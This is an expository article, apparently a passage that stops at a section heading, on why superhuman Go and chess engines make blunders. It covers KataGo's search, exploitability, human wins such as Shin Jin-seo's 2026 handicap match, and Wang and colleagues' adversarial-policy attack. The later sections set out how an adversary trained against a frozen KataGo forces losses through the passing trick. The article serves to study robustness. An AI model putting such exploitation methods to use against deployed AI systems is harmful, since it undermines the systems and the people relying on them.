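# Positions that confuse superhuman game-playing programs

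## How game engines choose moves and what makes one superhuman

An engine is a computer program that plays a board game. Chess engines overtook people first. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match, and the gap has widened since. Engines for Go, an East Asian board game with far more possible positions, overtook people in the second half of the 2010s. The leading engines for both games now play far better than any person, yet they make gross errors in certain positions that a competent amateur finds easy. Players and researchers have found such positions in both games, and related failures in the mathematical game Nim, in Atari video games, and in programs for poker, Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Understanding these cases requires a few rules of Go, an outline of two engine designs, and a clear idea of what "superhuman" means.

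### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Black begins. A stone never moves once placed, though the opponent may capture it. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines (diagonals do not count) form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures all its stones and takes them off the board. When two opposing groups are locked together and neither can escape, the one with fewer liberties is usually captured first, though the outcome also depends on whose turn it is.

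Some groups are permanently safe from capture. An empty point that a group encloses is called an eye. If a group has only one eye, the opponent can fill all the outside liberties and then play inside the eye, which takes the last liberty and captures the group. This fails against a group with two separate eyes, because a stone played into either eye has no liberty of its own and captures nothing while the other eye is open. Most rule sets forbid the move outright. Players call a group with two eyes alive, and a group that can neither escape nor make two eyes dead, even while its stones remain on the board.

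A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player counts the points that their stones occupy plus the empty points that only their stones surround. White receives a bonus for moving second, typically 7.5 points. When players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with several handicap stones on the board. Players may not make a move that recreates an earlier position.

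Human Go players normally stop early, agree on which stones are dead, and remove them before counting. Computer Go mostly uses the Tromp-Taylor rules, a short formal rule set with no such agreement. The official rules of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go engine, likewise have no clean-up phase under area scoring, so counting starts as soon as the game ends. A dead stone left on the board can therefore still score for its owner and keep the territory around it from counting for the opponent. KataGo's training rules make an exception only where an algorithm can prove that the surrounding territory is safe.

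### AlphaZero-style engines

Modern Go engines follow the pattern of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) started it from random play and gave it only the rules of each game. AlphaZero uses a neural network that takes a board position as input and has two outputs. One part of the network, called the policy network, gives each legal move a probability of being played. The other, called the value network, estimates how likely the player to move is to win.

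An engine can play from the policy network alone, by picking a move straight from those probabilities. Researchers call this playing without search. Normally, though, the engine looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step is a visit. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, gives the rule for a visit. The program starts at the current position and walks down the tree, at every position following the move *c* with the highest total of

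V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average value of the positions already explored beyond that move, P(c) is the move's probability from the policy network, N(c) is its number of visits, and N is the total number of visits to all moves at that position. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves that the policy network rates highly but the search has visited little. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds it, runs the network on it, and updates the averages along the path. Once the search has used all its visits, the engine generally plays the most visited move.

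Suppose a position has had 100 visits. If the policy network gives an unvisited move a probability of 20 per cent, the second term of the formula is 2.2, which is enough for the search to visit the move immediately. At a probability of 0.1 per cent the term is 0.011, and the search will not visit the move until the alternatives look hardly any better. This matters for later cases because the search may pass over the one reply that refutes a plan for a long time if that reply has a tiny probability.

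The network acquires its numbers through self-play. The program plays both sides of a game, using tree search for every move, and records two things: how the search divided its visits among the moves, and who won. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the error

(z − v)² − π · log p

in which *v* is the predicted result, *z* the actual one (+1, 0 or −1), *p* the policy network's probabilities and *π* the shares of visits. (The full expression has a further term that keeps the network's parameters small.) So the policy network learns to imitate the search, the value network learns to predict the winner, and the next round of search starts from better guesses. AlphaZero went through 44 million games of chess and 21 million of Go in this way.

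Wu points out that an entire game gives the value network only one noisy result to learn from, a win or a loss. KataGo therefore also learns to predict which player will own each point at the end. Together with other improvements, including changes to the network's structure and varying the amount of search from turn to turn, this cut the computation by a factor of about 50 compared with a similar Facebook program. Like AlphaZero, KataGo adds random noise to the policy network's probabilities during self-play so that it sometimes tries unusual moves. New projects, such as *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), still build on AlphaZero and KataGo. But the training positions are still, with few exceptions, ones that a player reaches against itself. The method does not guarantee a sensible estimate for a position unlike those, which is called out-of-distribution.

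### Chess engines and alpha-beta search

Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, has different origins. Its search uses the minimax principle. It selects the move that is best for the engine at the engine's turns and the move that is worst for the engine at the opponent's turns, and in this way carries the evaluations at the ends of the lines back to the current position. Chess engines give evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +200 means an advantage worth about two pawns.

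Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer as minimax with less work. Suppose the engine has found that move A is worth at least +30. It then considers move B, and the first reply it examines lowers the evaluation to −100. Move B is therefore worth at most −100, so the engine can drop it without examining the other replies. This kind of cut is safe, but Stockfish also uses rules of thumb, such as searching unpromising moves less deeply, which occasionally discard something that matters.

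For decades, chess engines evaluated positions using features that human experts had designed, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in August 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network runs fast on an ordinary processor because a typical chess move changes only part of its calculation. Stockfish dropped the handcrafted evaluation altogether in version 16.1.

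The two designs differ most in speed. In the 2017 comparison by Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero examined 80 thousand chess positions per second and Stockfish 70 million. Stockfish 18 examines over 500 million on the best hardware, according to its notes. The designs also handle errors differently. AlphaZero's tree search averages over many positions, so the value network's errors tend to cancel out, whereas alpha-beta search can carry the single largest error up to the root. But errors cancel only if some are too high and others too low, so if the network misjudges every position in a line for the same reason, the average is wrong too.

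The two families are less separate than they were. Stockfish's developers trained the network for version 19, released in 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions that they had rescored with a network from Leela, an open-source chess engine of the AlphaZero type. A blind spot in Leela's network could in principle pass to Stockfish's.

### What "superhuman" measures

Players' strength is usually stated on the Elo scale, which turns a difference in rating into an expected score. A win counts 1 and a draw one half, and for players A and B with ratings R the formula is

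expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. With a gap of 500 points, the exponent is −1.25 and the stronger player's expected score is 1 / 1.056, or about 0.95. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) cites ratings of 2747 for the first version of Stockfish and 3692 for Stockfish 18. With that gap of 945 points, the older version can expect to score less than half a point in 100 games.

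A Go engine's rating depends heavily on the number of visits per move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated how many visits the strongest KataGo network of 2022 needed to surpass the best human players. No suitable series of matches against leading professionals existed, so they compared KataGo with humans indirectly, through ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program that had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. They assumed that ELF OpenGo would beat the strongest living player at least nine times in ten, which puts it about 400 rating points higher. They then used results between engines to compare ELF OpenGo with KataGo at various settings.

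| KataGo network and search | Estimated rating | Comparison with people | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no search | 2738 | weak professional | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022, 8 visits | 3063 | within the world's top 500 | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022, 512 visits | 4500 | over 600 points above the top player | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023, 64 visits | 3951 | above the highest human rating on record, 3877 | Tseng and colleagues |
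| May 2024, 64 visits | 3967 | above the same record | Tseng and colleagues |

The 2022 network passes the best humans at about 128 visits. The last two rows, from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), show later networks doing so with 64. Both are modest amounts of search. On the online server KGS, a nearly identical network playing without search ranked about level with a top-100 European player, which supports the bottom of the scale. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that KGS ranks are rough, because people there play casually, may cheat by using an engine, and can play the same bot repeatedly until they find something that works.

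Twenty straight wins establish only that the win rate is above 83 per cent, at the usual level of confidence. More importantly, every step in the chain assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a margin that the ratings predict. The margins in the table are large enough to allow for considerable error, and KataGo with a few hundred visits is without serious doubt much stronger than any professional in normal play. But a rating is an average over the opponents who happened to take part, so it doesn't measure how an engine would do against the opponent best able to exploit its weaknesses.

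### Exploitability and the limits of self-play

Game theory measures that worst case by a strategy's exploitability, which is the amount the best possible opponent gains against it beyond what perfect play by both sides would give. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, perfect play gives each side an average of zero. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round. No other reply does better, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. Choosing each option a third of the time reduces it to zero.

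The same game shows why a ranking can fail. Rock loses to paper, paper to scissors, and scissors to rock. No list of ratings can represent this pattern, which is called non-transitivity. Beating a strong player also does not make the winner strong. A player who always chooses paper beats one who favors rock, but loses every round to anyone who notices and plays scissors.

In theory, self-play should remove exploitable habits. In the classic idealised version, each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the average of the other's past play. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player has played too much rock, the other plays paper, the first then responds with scissors, and the swings in the averages shrink over time. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the averages provably converge to an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy.

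Practical self-play differs from the theory in nearly every respect. The program makes a small adjustment to a neural network where the theory calls for an exact best reply. AlphaZero plays against its latest version rather than an average of its past versions, and a program that learns only to beat its latest version can cycle between strategies, as from rock to paper to scissors and back. The theory also assumes that training covers every relevant situation adequately, but even tens of millions of games reach only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^172 positions in Go. Tseng and colleagues suspect a further cause: an opponent with the same strength and habits may discourage exploration, so that training settles on a way of judging groups that works well only between the two copies.

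How much this matters for a strong engine was an open question. Earlier theoretical work had argued that real games such as Go become more transitive as skill rises, with cycles confined to weak players. Wang and colleagues challenged this by training programs that beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. Researchers can compute exploitability exactly for some small games but not for a Go engine, where an opponent trained this way gives a lower bound.

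### Wrong evaluations, wrong moves and lost games

Reports of engine failures often fail to distinguish wrong evaluations from wrong moves. A wrong evaluation is a false estimate of who stands better. It need not lead to a wrong move, which is one that gives up a result the engine could have had. In some blocked chess positions, for example, an engine reports a large advantage although neither side can make progress. If every sensible move keeps the draw, the engine has not played a wrong move. But for someone using the engine to analyse a game, the wrong evaluation is itself a failure.

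Search may also correct a wrong evaluation before the engine chooses a move. Tseng and colleagues set up by hand a small Go position that contains a ring-shaped group and that Black is winning. An engine they had trained gave White a winning chance of about 80 per cent at 512 visits, but 6.5 per cent at 2,048 visits. A claim that an engine "misjudges" a position therefore means little unless it includes the amount of search.

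Wrong moves do not always lose games. A superhuman engine is usually so far ahead of a human opponent that it can make several and still win. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the authors, found it quite simple to make one KataGo network blunder when it played almost without search. He had more trouble keeping its lead narrow enough for the blunders to change the result.

How the position came about matters just as much. A flaw that comes up once in 10,000 ordinary games and always loses the game lowers the engine's average score by a hundredth of a percentage point. That is far too little to show in a rating, and self-play gives the engine few chances to correct the flaw. But an opponent who knows the flaw and can steer towards it may win nearly every time. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard than average strength. They call a system human-robust if an opponent cannot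 lead it into "game-losing blunders that a human would not commit".

It is not always clear whether a player reached an engine's weak spot by chance or steered towards it, since some weak spots occur in commonly played sequences. One is the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner opening that professionals know well. Early versions of KataGo misplayed it, and the developer corrected this by adding positions from the sequence to the training. KataGo now starts 14 per cent of its self-play games from specially chosen positions that self-play rarely reaches. Tseng and colleagues trained their own engine without those positions, to roughly the level of a top professional, and commissioned two games against Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional. Li played the Flying Dagger in the first game, gained a large early advantage and won. They asked him to avoid that opening in the second game, and the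 engine won.

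## Lee Sedol in 2016 and Shin Jin-seo in 2026: human wins over Go engines in ordinary play

Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional and one of the strongest players of his generation, played five games in Seoul in March 2016 against AlphaGo, DeepMind's forerunner of AlphaZero. AlphaGo had no known weakness for him to exploit. DeepMind had released only a few of its games, and Lee could not practise against it. He lost the first three games, won the fourth and lost the fifth.

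### Move 78

AlphaGo's policy network had first learned to predict the moves of strong amateurs on the KGS server, and the search used those predictions to decide which moves to examine. The program evaluated a position by averaging the value network's estimate with the results of fast, rough games it played to the end.

Lee had White in the fourth game. He took territory along the edges and let Black build a large framework in the centre, so the result depended on whether he could break into it. Move 78 was a wedge, a white stone placed between two black stones in the middle of that framework. DeepMind later said that AlphaGo had given the move a probability of 1 in 10,000. KataGo's search rule, described in the previous section, has the same general form as AlphaGo's. Under KataGo's rule, the policy term for an unvisited move with that probability is only 0.11 even after a million visits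 to the position, so AlphaGo had probably examined the wedge very little before Lee played it.

AlphaGo's error was in its reply, not in the low probability, since most legal moves deserve a low probability. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote on Twitter during the game that move 79 was the mistake. The value network still put AlphaGo's chances of winning at about 70 per cent at that point. The estimate fell sharply only around move 87, so until then the program chose its moves based on a lead it did not have.

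Once AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning dropped, its play collapsed. It made a series of moves that could succeed only if Lee overlooked an obvious answer, and it lost points each time he gave that answer. It played this way because it maximised its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. When every sensible move loses, such a program doesn't favour a narrow defeat over a heavy one, so it may give its highest rating to a move that needs a blunder from the opponent. Forcing exchanges also delay the bad outcome beyond the depth of the search. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

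In a 2019 interview with the Yonhap news agency, Lee said the wedge should not have worked against a correct reply, and he attributed his win to a bug. He said FineArt, a strong Chinese engine, also lost in very strange ways when it did lose.

DeepMind's explanation was similar. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, has called such failures "delusions", in which the program misjudges a position and keeps misjudging it for many moves. In a 2020 interview he argued that the remedy was to let the program find and correct its own errors through self-play. AlphaGo Zero, which learned through self-play without any human games, beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. This is clear evidence that AlphaGo Zero was stronger, but much weaker evidence that the delusions had gone, because neither program was searching for gaps in the other's play.

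### Ladders

Go players had meanwhile found weaknesses in the newer engines that were easier to describe. One was the ladder, a capturing technique that beginners learn in their first weeks. The attacker reduces a group to one liberty, the defender adds a stone to give it two, and the attacker takes one away again. This repeats in a diagonal staircase across the board until the group reaches the edge and is captured. But if the group meets a friendly stone on the way, it escapes and leaves the attacker with a long string of weak stones. A stone in the opposite corner can therefore decide the fight, so a player has to follow the whole staircase before starting it.

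Reading a ladder is simple for a conventional program because each step offers hardly any choice. It is harder for an AlphaZero-style engine. The engine's network passes information between neighbouring points, layer by layer, so it takes many layers to connect opposite corners. Its search divides visits among competing moves, so it may never follow a 60-move ladder to the end. DeepMind reported in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders surprisingly late in training, although people learn them early.

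KataGo avoids the problem by using a small piece of ordinary code to work out whether ladders succeed and giving the network the answers as part of its input. One set of inputs marks the stones that the opponent can catch in a ladder, on the current board and on the boards one and two turns earlier. Another marks the moves that would catch an enemy group. The network still has to learn how to use this information, such as when to play a stone on the far side of the board that both breaks a ladder and does something useful there.

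### The flying dagger

Engines needed a different fix for the flying dagger, which Ryan Li used to beat an engine that had no special training in it. The flying dagger is a joseki, a worked-out corner sequence that gives both sides an equal result if neither makes a mistake, and is named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. It starts with a corner invasion, and some variations run past 50 moves and fill about a quarter of the board. In most joseki a player can stop partway and play elsewhere, but in this one players must answer most moves at once, and a wrong answer can ruin the position.

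For this weakness, KataGo's developer, David Wu, relied on the extra self-play positions mentioned in the previous section, without adding a calculation to the code. Such training suits a weakness that always appears in a corner and in much the same shape. A general calculation is more useful for ladders, because they can start anywhere on the board and run into any arrangement of stones.

In an online discussion with Wu, Wang and colleagues said that both weaknesses used to be widespread among Go engines. They said that, because of targeted countermeasures, neither now lets anyone win consistently against a top program. KataGo's contributors still collect positions that the engine misreads, mostly very complicated life-and-death problems, and train it on them.

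### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 a human player again used the flying dagger to beat an engine, this time one that had been trained thoroughly on the sequence. Shin Jin-seo, the South Korean who has led the world rankings by a wide margin, played three games against KataGo in Seoul, taking Black with a two-stone handicap.

A two-stone handicap works as if Black moved, White passed and Black moved again. White's bonus is also cut from the usual 7.5 points to half a point. The Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed by Lantz in *go lives*, values the whole advantage at about 18 points. A 2026 report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, puts Black's estimated lead at the start of the last game at 18.5 points, with a 99 per cent chance of winning. One Korean account describes the 18.5 points as a bonus for KataGo, but this must be a mistake, since a bonus of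 that size would have cancelled the handicap.

The time limits also favoured Shin. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese report on the second game, he had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. 김 (2026) reported for ZDNet Korea, in *신진서, 최강 바둑 AI '카타고'에 2연승…역전 우승*, that KataGo ran on a system set up by the Go server Tygem, with four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards. These are consumer cards from 2020, but 20 seconds on four of them probably allows tens of thousands of visits, far more than the 128 or so that the 2022 network needed to surpass the best humans.

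| Game | Date | Result | Moves | Points KataGo made up, from a start of about 18.5 behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 | all of them |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 | about 14 |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 | about 7 |

The Chinese report gives 299 moves for the second game. Korean reports from that day, including 천 (2026), *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, give 290, which is the better figure.

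KataGo opened the first game with a very unusual approach to one of Shin's corners. According to Morse, Shin took this to mean that the engine was choosing moves to exploit him specifically, and he played too defensively. He then tried to make up for it by starting a fight in the centre, and lost.

His plan for the second game was to give the engine fewer chances to gain points. With a lead of 18 points, he only had to reach the end of the game before losing it all, and he lost a little with almost every decision. Over the whole game he gave up about 14 points in 145 moves, or roughly a tenth of a point per move. The flying dagger let him fill a large part of the board with memorised moves, many of them from KataGo's own analysis. At his average rate of loss, playing 25 moves from memory saves two or three points. The real saving was probably larger, since a settled corner also removes the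 fights that could have started there.

Morse thinks Shin calculated variations at least as accurately as KataGo throughout the match. In his view, the engine was better at judging which of several playable positions was slightly better, but a player following a memorised sequence doesn't need that judgement. KataGo's search also doesn't account for what a human opponent may have memorised. If the opponent already knows a line that would be extremely difficult to work out at the board, the search doesn't give that line a lower priority.

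The plan alone did not decide the game. Shin said afterwards that the opening had gone well but that at one point in the middle game he thought he was losing. KataGo attacked, and he survived the fight, which Morse says no one had done before.

The third game had no comparable fight. Shin built a large territory along the top and in the centre and, as Morse describes it, used part of his lead to simplify the position. He gave up about 7 points in 110 moves. Shin told reporters that playing so defensively had been hard because he had to set aside his usual style.

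He also observed that KataGo does not gamble when it is behind. AlphaGo chose moves only by the chance of winning, and when it collapsed in 2016, its moves in the lost position became absurd. KataGo also gives weight to the score, so in a lost position it keeps playing good moves that reduce the margin of defeat. That is more sensible against an equal, but a human who gives a weaker player a handicap instead sets problems and waits for mistakes.

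KataGo can learn aggressive moves that a weaker opponent will struggle to refute, because some of its training games give one side more visits than the other and the network receives the imbalance as an input. Morse believes the organisers had turned this handicap mode down or off, though the odd opening in the first game had made him suspect the opposite. He considers that opening move extremely unlikely with the mode off, so the exact settings remain uncertain.

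### What the match measures

Some of the coverage was misleading. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, and its headline didn't mention the two stones he received. None of the three games was even, and amateurs had already beaten KataGo while giving it nine stones, using a trick that exploits ring-shaped groups. 천 more accurately says that Shin was the first to beat it in an official game, with two stones.

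The match gives a rough upper limit on KataGo's advantage over the best human player, which was not clearly more than two stones under these conditions. Three games are too few to fix the figure precisely. Two wins out of three are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true winning chance for Shin anywhere between 9 and 99 per cent. The margins of the two wins add some information, but they do not translate directly into the handicap he would need. Morse does not believe that Shin could have held his own with a much smaller head start, even though he gave up only 7 points in the third game. Much of what Shin did was possible only because he could give up points, and a closer game would have forced him into the complications he was avoiding.

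Even so, the result surprised many people who follow Go engines. AlphaGo had beaten Lee 4–1, AlphaGo Zero had beaten that version of AlphaGo 100–0, and KataGo is almost certainly much stronger than the 2016 program. According to 김, many in the Go world had thought beforehand that a single win for Shin would be an achievement. They had reason to be cautious, because FineArt regularly gives professionals two stones online and, by Morse's estimate, wins about 90 per cent of those games. If Shin had a 10 per cent chance of winning each game, his chance of winning at least two of the three would have been about 3 per cent.

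Part of the surprise comes from treating a winning percentage as a measure of how much stronger one player is. Suppose an engine outplays a person by 14 points in an average game, with a standard deviation of 7 points. The engine wins about 98 per cent of even games. With an 18-point start, the person wins about 72 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that an engine can be practically unbeatable in even games without being many stones stronger. Go players used to say that a top professional would need three stones against God. Morse thinks KataGo is within one stone of perfect play, so a gap of about two stones between Shin and KataGo would fit the old saying rather well.

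The playing conditions explain some of the rest. FineArt's online opponents play casually, at a minute a move, while Shin had five hours and was playing for a large prize. Shin is also an exceptional player, and Morse considers him the strongest in history.

The engine's settings may matter more than any of this. Posters in an Online-Go forum thread, *Anyone else looking forward to this?*, described another program that plays trick moves against professionals. It won two games in which it gave five stones and lost when it gave four. An engine trained to trouble people could plausibly give more than two stones, though anonymous posts are weak evidence and one poster thought the losing humans had played badly. The sponsors of Shin's match intend to test something close to this. They want to hold the event every year, and Morse expects that next time KataGo, still giving two stones, may have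 its handicap mode on and be free to calculate during its opponent's turns.

None of the explanations requires a blind spot, and the 2026 games show no sign of one. In 2016 AlphaGo's value network estimated a comfortable lead in a position that was going wrong, whereas KataGo correctly rated Black far ahead at the start of the 2026 games. Its 99 per cent estimate assumed two players of its own strength, so even Shin's loss in the first game does not show that the estimate was wrong. KataGo does make errors, and Shin has sometimes rejected its recommended move as a mistake in commentaries on his championship games. But these are mostly small errors that only a player of his strength could identify. Morse says that Shin did not use the known tricks against KataGo, and that the most obvious of them no longer work.

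## Training an opponent against KataGo: the passing trick

Players found ladders and the flying dagger by playing and studying games. Wang and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo automatically, by training a second program solely to beat it. They call KataGo the victim and the second program the adversary. Their first adversary won almost every game against KataGo playing without search, using a trick that depends on how computers score Go.

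### Origins in simulated robots

The approach started with robots in a physics simulator. Researchers already knew that tiny changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, but an attacker usually can't edit what another system observes. A pedestrian, for example, can't alter pixels in a car's camera image but can choose how to move in front of the car. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether an attacker could exploit another system through actions alone.

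The victims were humanoid robots that other researchers had trained through self-play for at least 680 million time steps. In one game, a runner must cross a finish line and a blocker must stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of the time. The adversarial blocker won 86 per cent after 20 million steps of training, less than 3 per cent of what the runner had received. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

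Gleave and colleagues then hid the adversary from the runner by fixing the opponent's reported position at a typical starting value. The runner now won 99 per cent of games against the adversary, although it did much worse against the ordinary blocker. So the adversary had been winning through what the runner observed, not by physically obstructing it. Blockers that lay still or moved at random won less than 1 per cent of games, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the adversary's wins, and training had found the particular postures that disrupted this runner.

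Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. But when Gleave and colleagues trained a new adversary against the improved runner, the new adversary won at least as often as the first had, by lying in the runner's path and tripping it.

### What the attacker can do

Wang and colleagues applied the idea to Go. Their adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. The attacker can run the victim's network on any position and read its output, but cannot see its weights, the numbers that training sets. Anyone who can run a copy of an engine has at least this much access.

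The victim is also frozen, meaning it doesn't learn during the attack. This is realistic, since developers usually release a finished network and leave it unchanged. Freezing the victim also makes the attacker's task much easier, because the victim's replies become part of the environment, which turns a two-player game into a one-player problem that ordinary training methods can handle.

Beating KataGo would not by itself reveal a weakness, because a better Go program could also do it. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked how much computation the adversary used and had amateurs play against it to check for non-transitivity.

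### How the adversary trains and searches

The adversary's network starts from random weights. It is much smaller than KataGo's and needs about 2 per cent of the computation per position. Starting from a copy of KataGo would have required access to its weights and would probably have produced a somewhat stronger ordinary player. A random start makes the adversary more likely to try moves that a good player would dismiss.

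The adversary then repeatedly plays against the frozen victim, a method Wang and colleagues call victim-play. It learns only from positions where it was its turn to move, because learning from KataGo's turns as well would teach it to imitate KataGo.

The adversary's tree search also differs from the one used in self-play, where one network can predict both sides' moves because both sides are the same program. In victim-play, a single network would give false predictions, so the search uses a different network for each side. On the adversary's turns, it follows nearly the same rule as KataGo. On the victim's turns, it samples a move from the probabilities given by the victim's policy network.

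This changes which plans look good. Suppose a plan fails against only one reply, and KataGo's policy network gives that reply a probability of 0.1 per cent. An ordinary search drops the plan once it finds the refutation, because it treats the opponent's best reply as the one that will be played. The adversary's search meets the refutation only about once in a thousand tries, so it still rates the plan highly. The plan is bad Go, but it should work against KataGo if KataGo chooses its moves directly from its policy network.

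If KataGo searches before moving, it may find the refutation, which would make the prediction wrong. Wang and colleagues describe several ways of predicting the victim's replies, and the more accurate ones require more computation.

| Variant | How it predicts a reply | Cost of each prediction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | draws from the victim's policy network | one run of the victim's network | ignores the victim's search |
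| Averaged sampling | does the same, but averages over rotated and mirrored boards as KataGo does | up to eight runs | ignores the victim's search |
| Recursive | carries out the victim's own tree search | one run for every visit the victim makes | very slow against a victim that searches deeply |
| Learned model (proposed) | draws from a copy of the victim's network retrained to predict its moves | one run, plus the retraining | needs the victim's weights |

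Against a victim with 4,096 visits per move, the recursive variant makes the adversary's search take about 4,000 times as much computation. Wang and colleagues therefore trained with plain sampling and used the recursive variant mainly in tests. Simulating only part of the victim's search can still help. They examined five positions in which a later adversary had made a mistake and lost a winning position against KataGo with a million visits. Simulating 10 of the victim's visits corrected the mistake in two positions, 100 visits corrected it in three, and the last position needed 100,000.

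A randomly initialised network would lose every game to a strong engine and could learn little from the results. Wang and colleagues therefore started the adversary against weaker versions of KataGo. The KataGo project publishes networks from every stage of its training, and the adversary moved on to a later one whenever it won more than half its games. The first attack used six networks, none of them with search. The earliest came from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. The adversary also predicted who would own each point, as KataGo does, which let it learn something from games it lost.

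### A parallel attack on AlphaZero

Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) independently developed a similar method in *Approximate Exploitability*. They trained an opponent to approximate the best response, so that they could estimate exploitability in games too large for an exact calculation. In several small games where they could calculate exploitability exactly, their method recovered about 95 per cent of it or more.

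In Go they attacked two AlphaZero-type engines, which each used 800 visits per move and differed in how their value networks were trained. The attack's search, like the sampling variant, predicted the victim's replies from the victim's policy network alone. The stronger engine won about 77 per cent of its games against the other, yet the trained opponent beat the stronger engine in roughly 40 per cent of games and the weaker one in only 20 per cent. A developer who compared the engines only by playing them against each other would have chosen the more exploitable one.

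These opponents had faced a victim searching with the full 800 visits from the start. When Timbers and colleagues instead raised the victim's search in steps from 1 visit to 800, the trained opponent did much better, winning around 90 per cent of games by their estimate. Wang and colleagues interpreted the published curves more cautiously, putting the win rate at 90 per cent against AlphaZero without search and 65 per cent at 800 visits.

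Even the lower figure shows that an engine that uses some search can still be vulnerable, but not that a clearly superhuman engine is. Nobody outside the company can test this copy of AlphaZero, and it has no published games against people. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength by comparing it with other programs, and their estimates ranged from about the world's top 300 to slightly better than the best human, depending on the program.

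### How the passing trick works

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network of 2022, which played without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, at most 0.13 per cent of the 15,881 or more such days used to train KataGo. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the adversary averaged about 0.998, whereas two perfect players sharing the colours equally would average zero. KataGo's exploitability without search was therefore at least about 0.998, out of a possible 1.

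In a typical game, the adversary secures one corner and lets KataGo take the rest of the board, but leaves stones scattered through KataGo's area. A person would call these stones dead because KataGo could capture them at any time. KataGo then appears to be far ahead and passes. The adversary also passes, which ends the game, and the computer scores the board with those stones still on it.

As an invented but realistic example, suppose the adversary plays Black and holds a corner worth 116 points. The other 245 points consist of 60 white stones, 35 scattered black stones and 150 empty points, and White gets a 6.5-point bonus for moving second. Human players would remove the scattered stones and give White the whole area, so White would win by 245 + 6.5 − 116 = 135.5 points. Under the computer rules, the scattered stones stay and count for Black. If every empty area outside the corner touches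 at least one of them, none of the 150 empty points counts for White. Black then scores 116 + 35 = 151, White scores 60 + 6.5 = 66.5, and Black wins by 84.5.

KataGo's rules make an exception for provably safe territory, but its large, loosely held areas don't qualify. KataGo could have won easily by playing on and capturing the opponent's scattered stones.

Wang and colleagues checked 250 games to see whether passing caused KataGo's losses. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and it won the other three, in which it did not pass. After its last move, it always estimated its winning chance at more than 99.5 per cent. On average it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. In the terms used earlier, a wrong evaluation led to a wrong move that lost the game.

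The adversary's much smaller network predicted that the adversary would win 98.6 per cent of the same games, and it won 98.8 per cent. A neural network can therefore evaluate such positions. Wang and colleagues suggest that KataGo misjudged them because they were so unlike the games it had played against itself. That fits the evidence, though the adversary had an advantage in this comparison because its training consisted of such games.

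The researchers also tried several very simple players. Playing without search, the first KataGo network that the adversary had trained against lost every game to a player that moved at random and passed when passing would win. The 2022 network was harder to beat. The best simple player, which placed stones at random around the edge of the board, won 45 per cent of its games as White and almost none as Black. Its wins came mostly from White's bonus points. The trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points, so it had learned to do more than the simple players could.

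The trained opponent had not learned to play Go well. One of the paper's authors, a novice, beat it overwhelmingly as both Black and White. It was also highly specialised. As it continued training against the 2022 network, its win rate against the earlier network fell to about 22 per cent.

### What happens when KataGo searches

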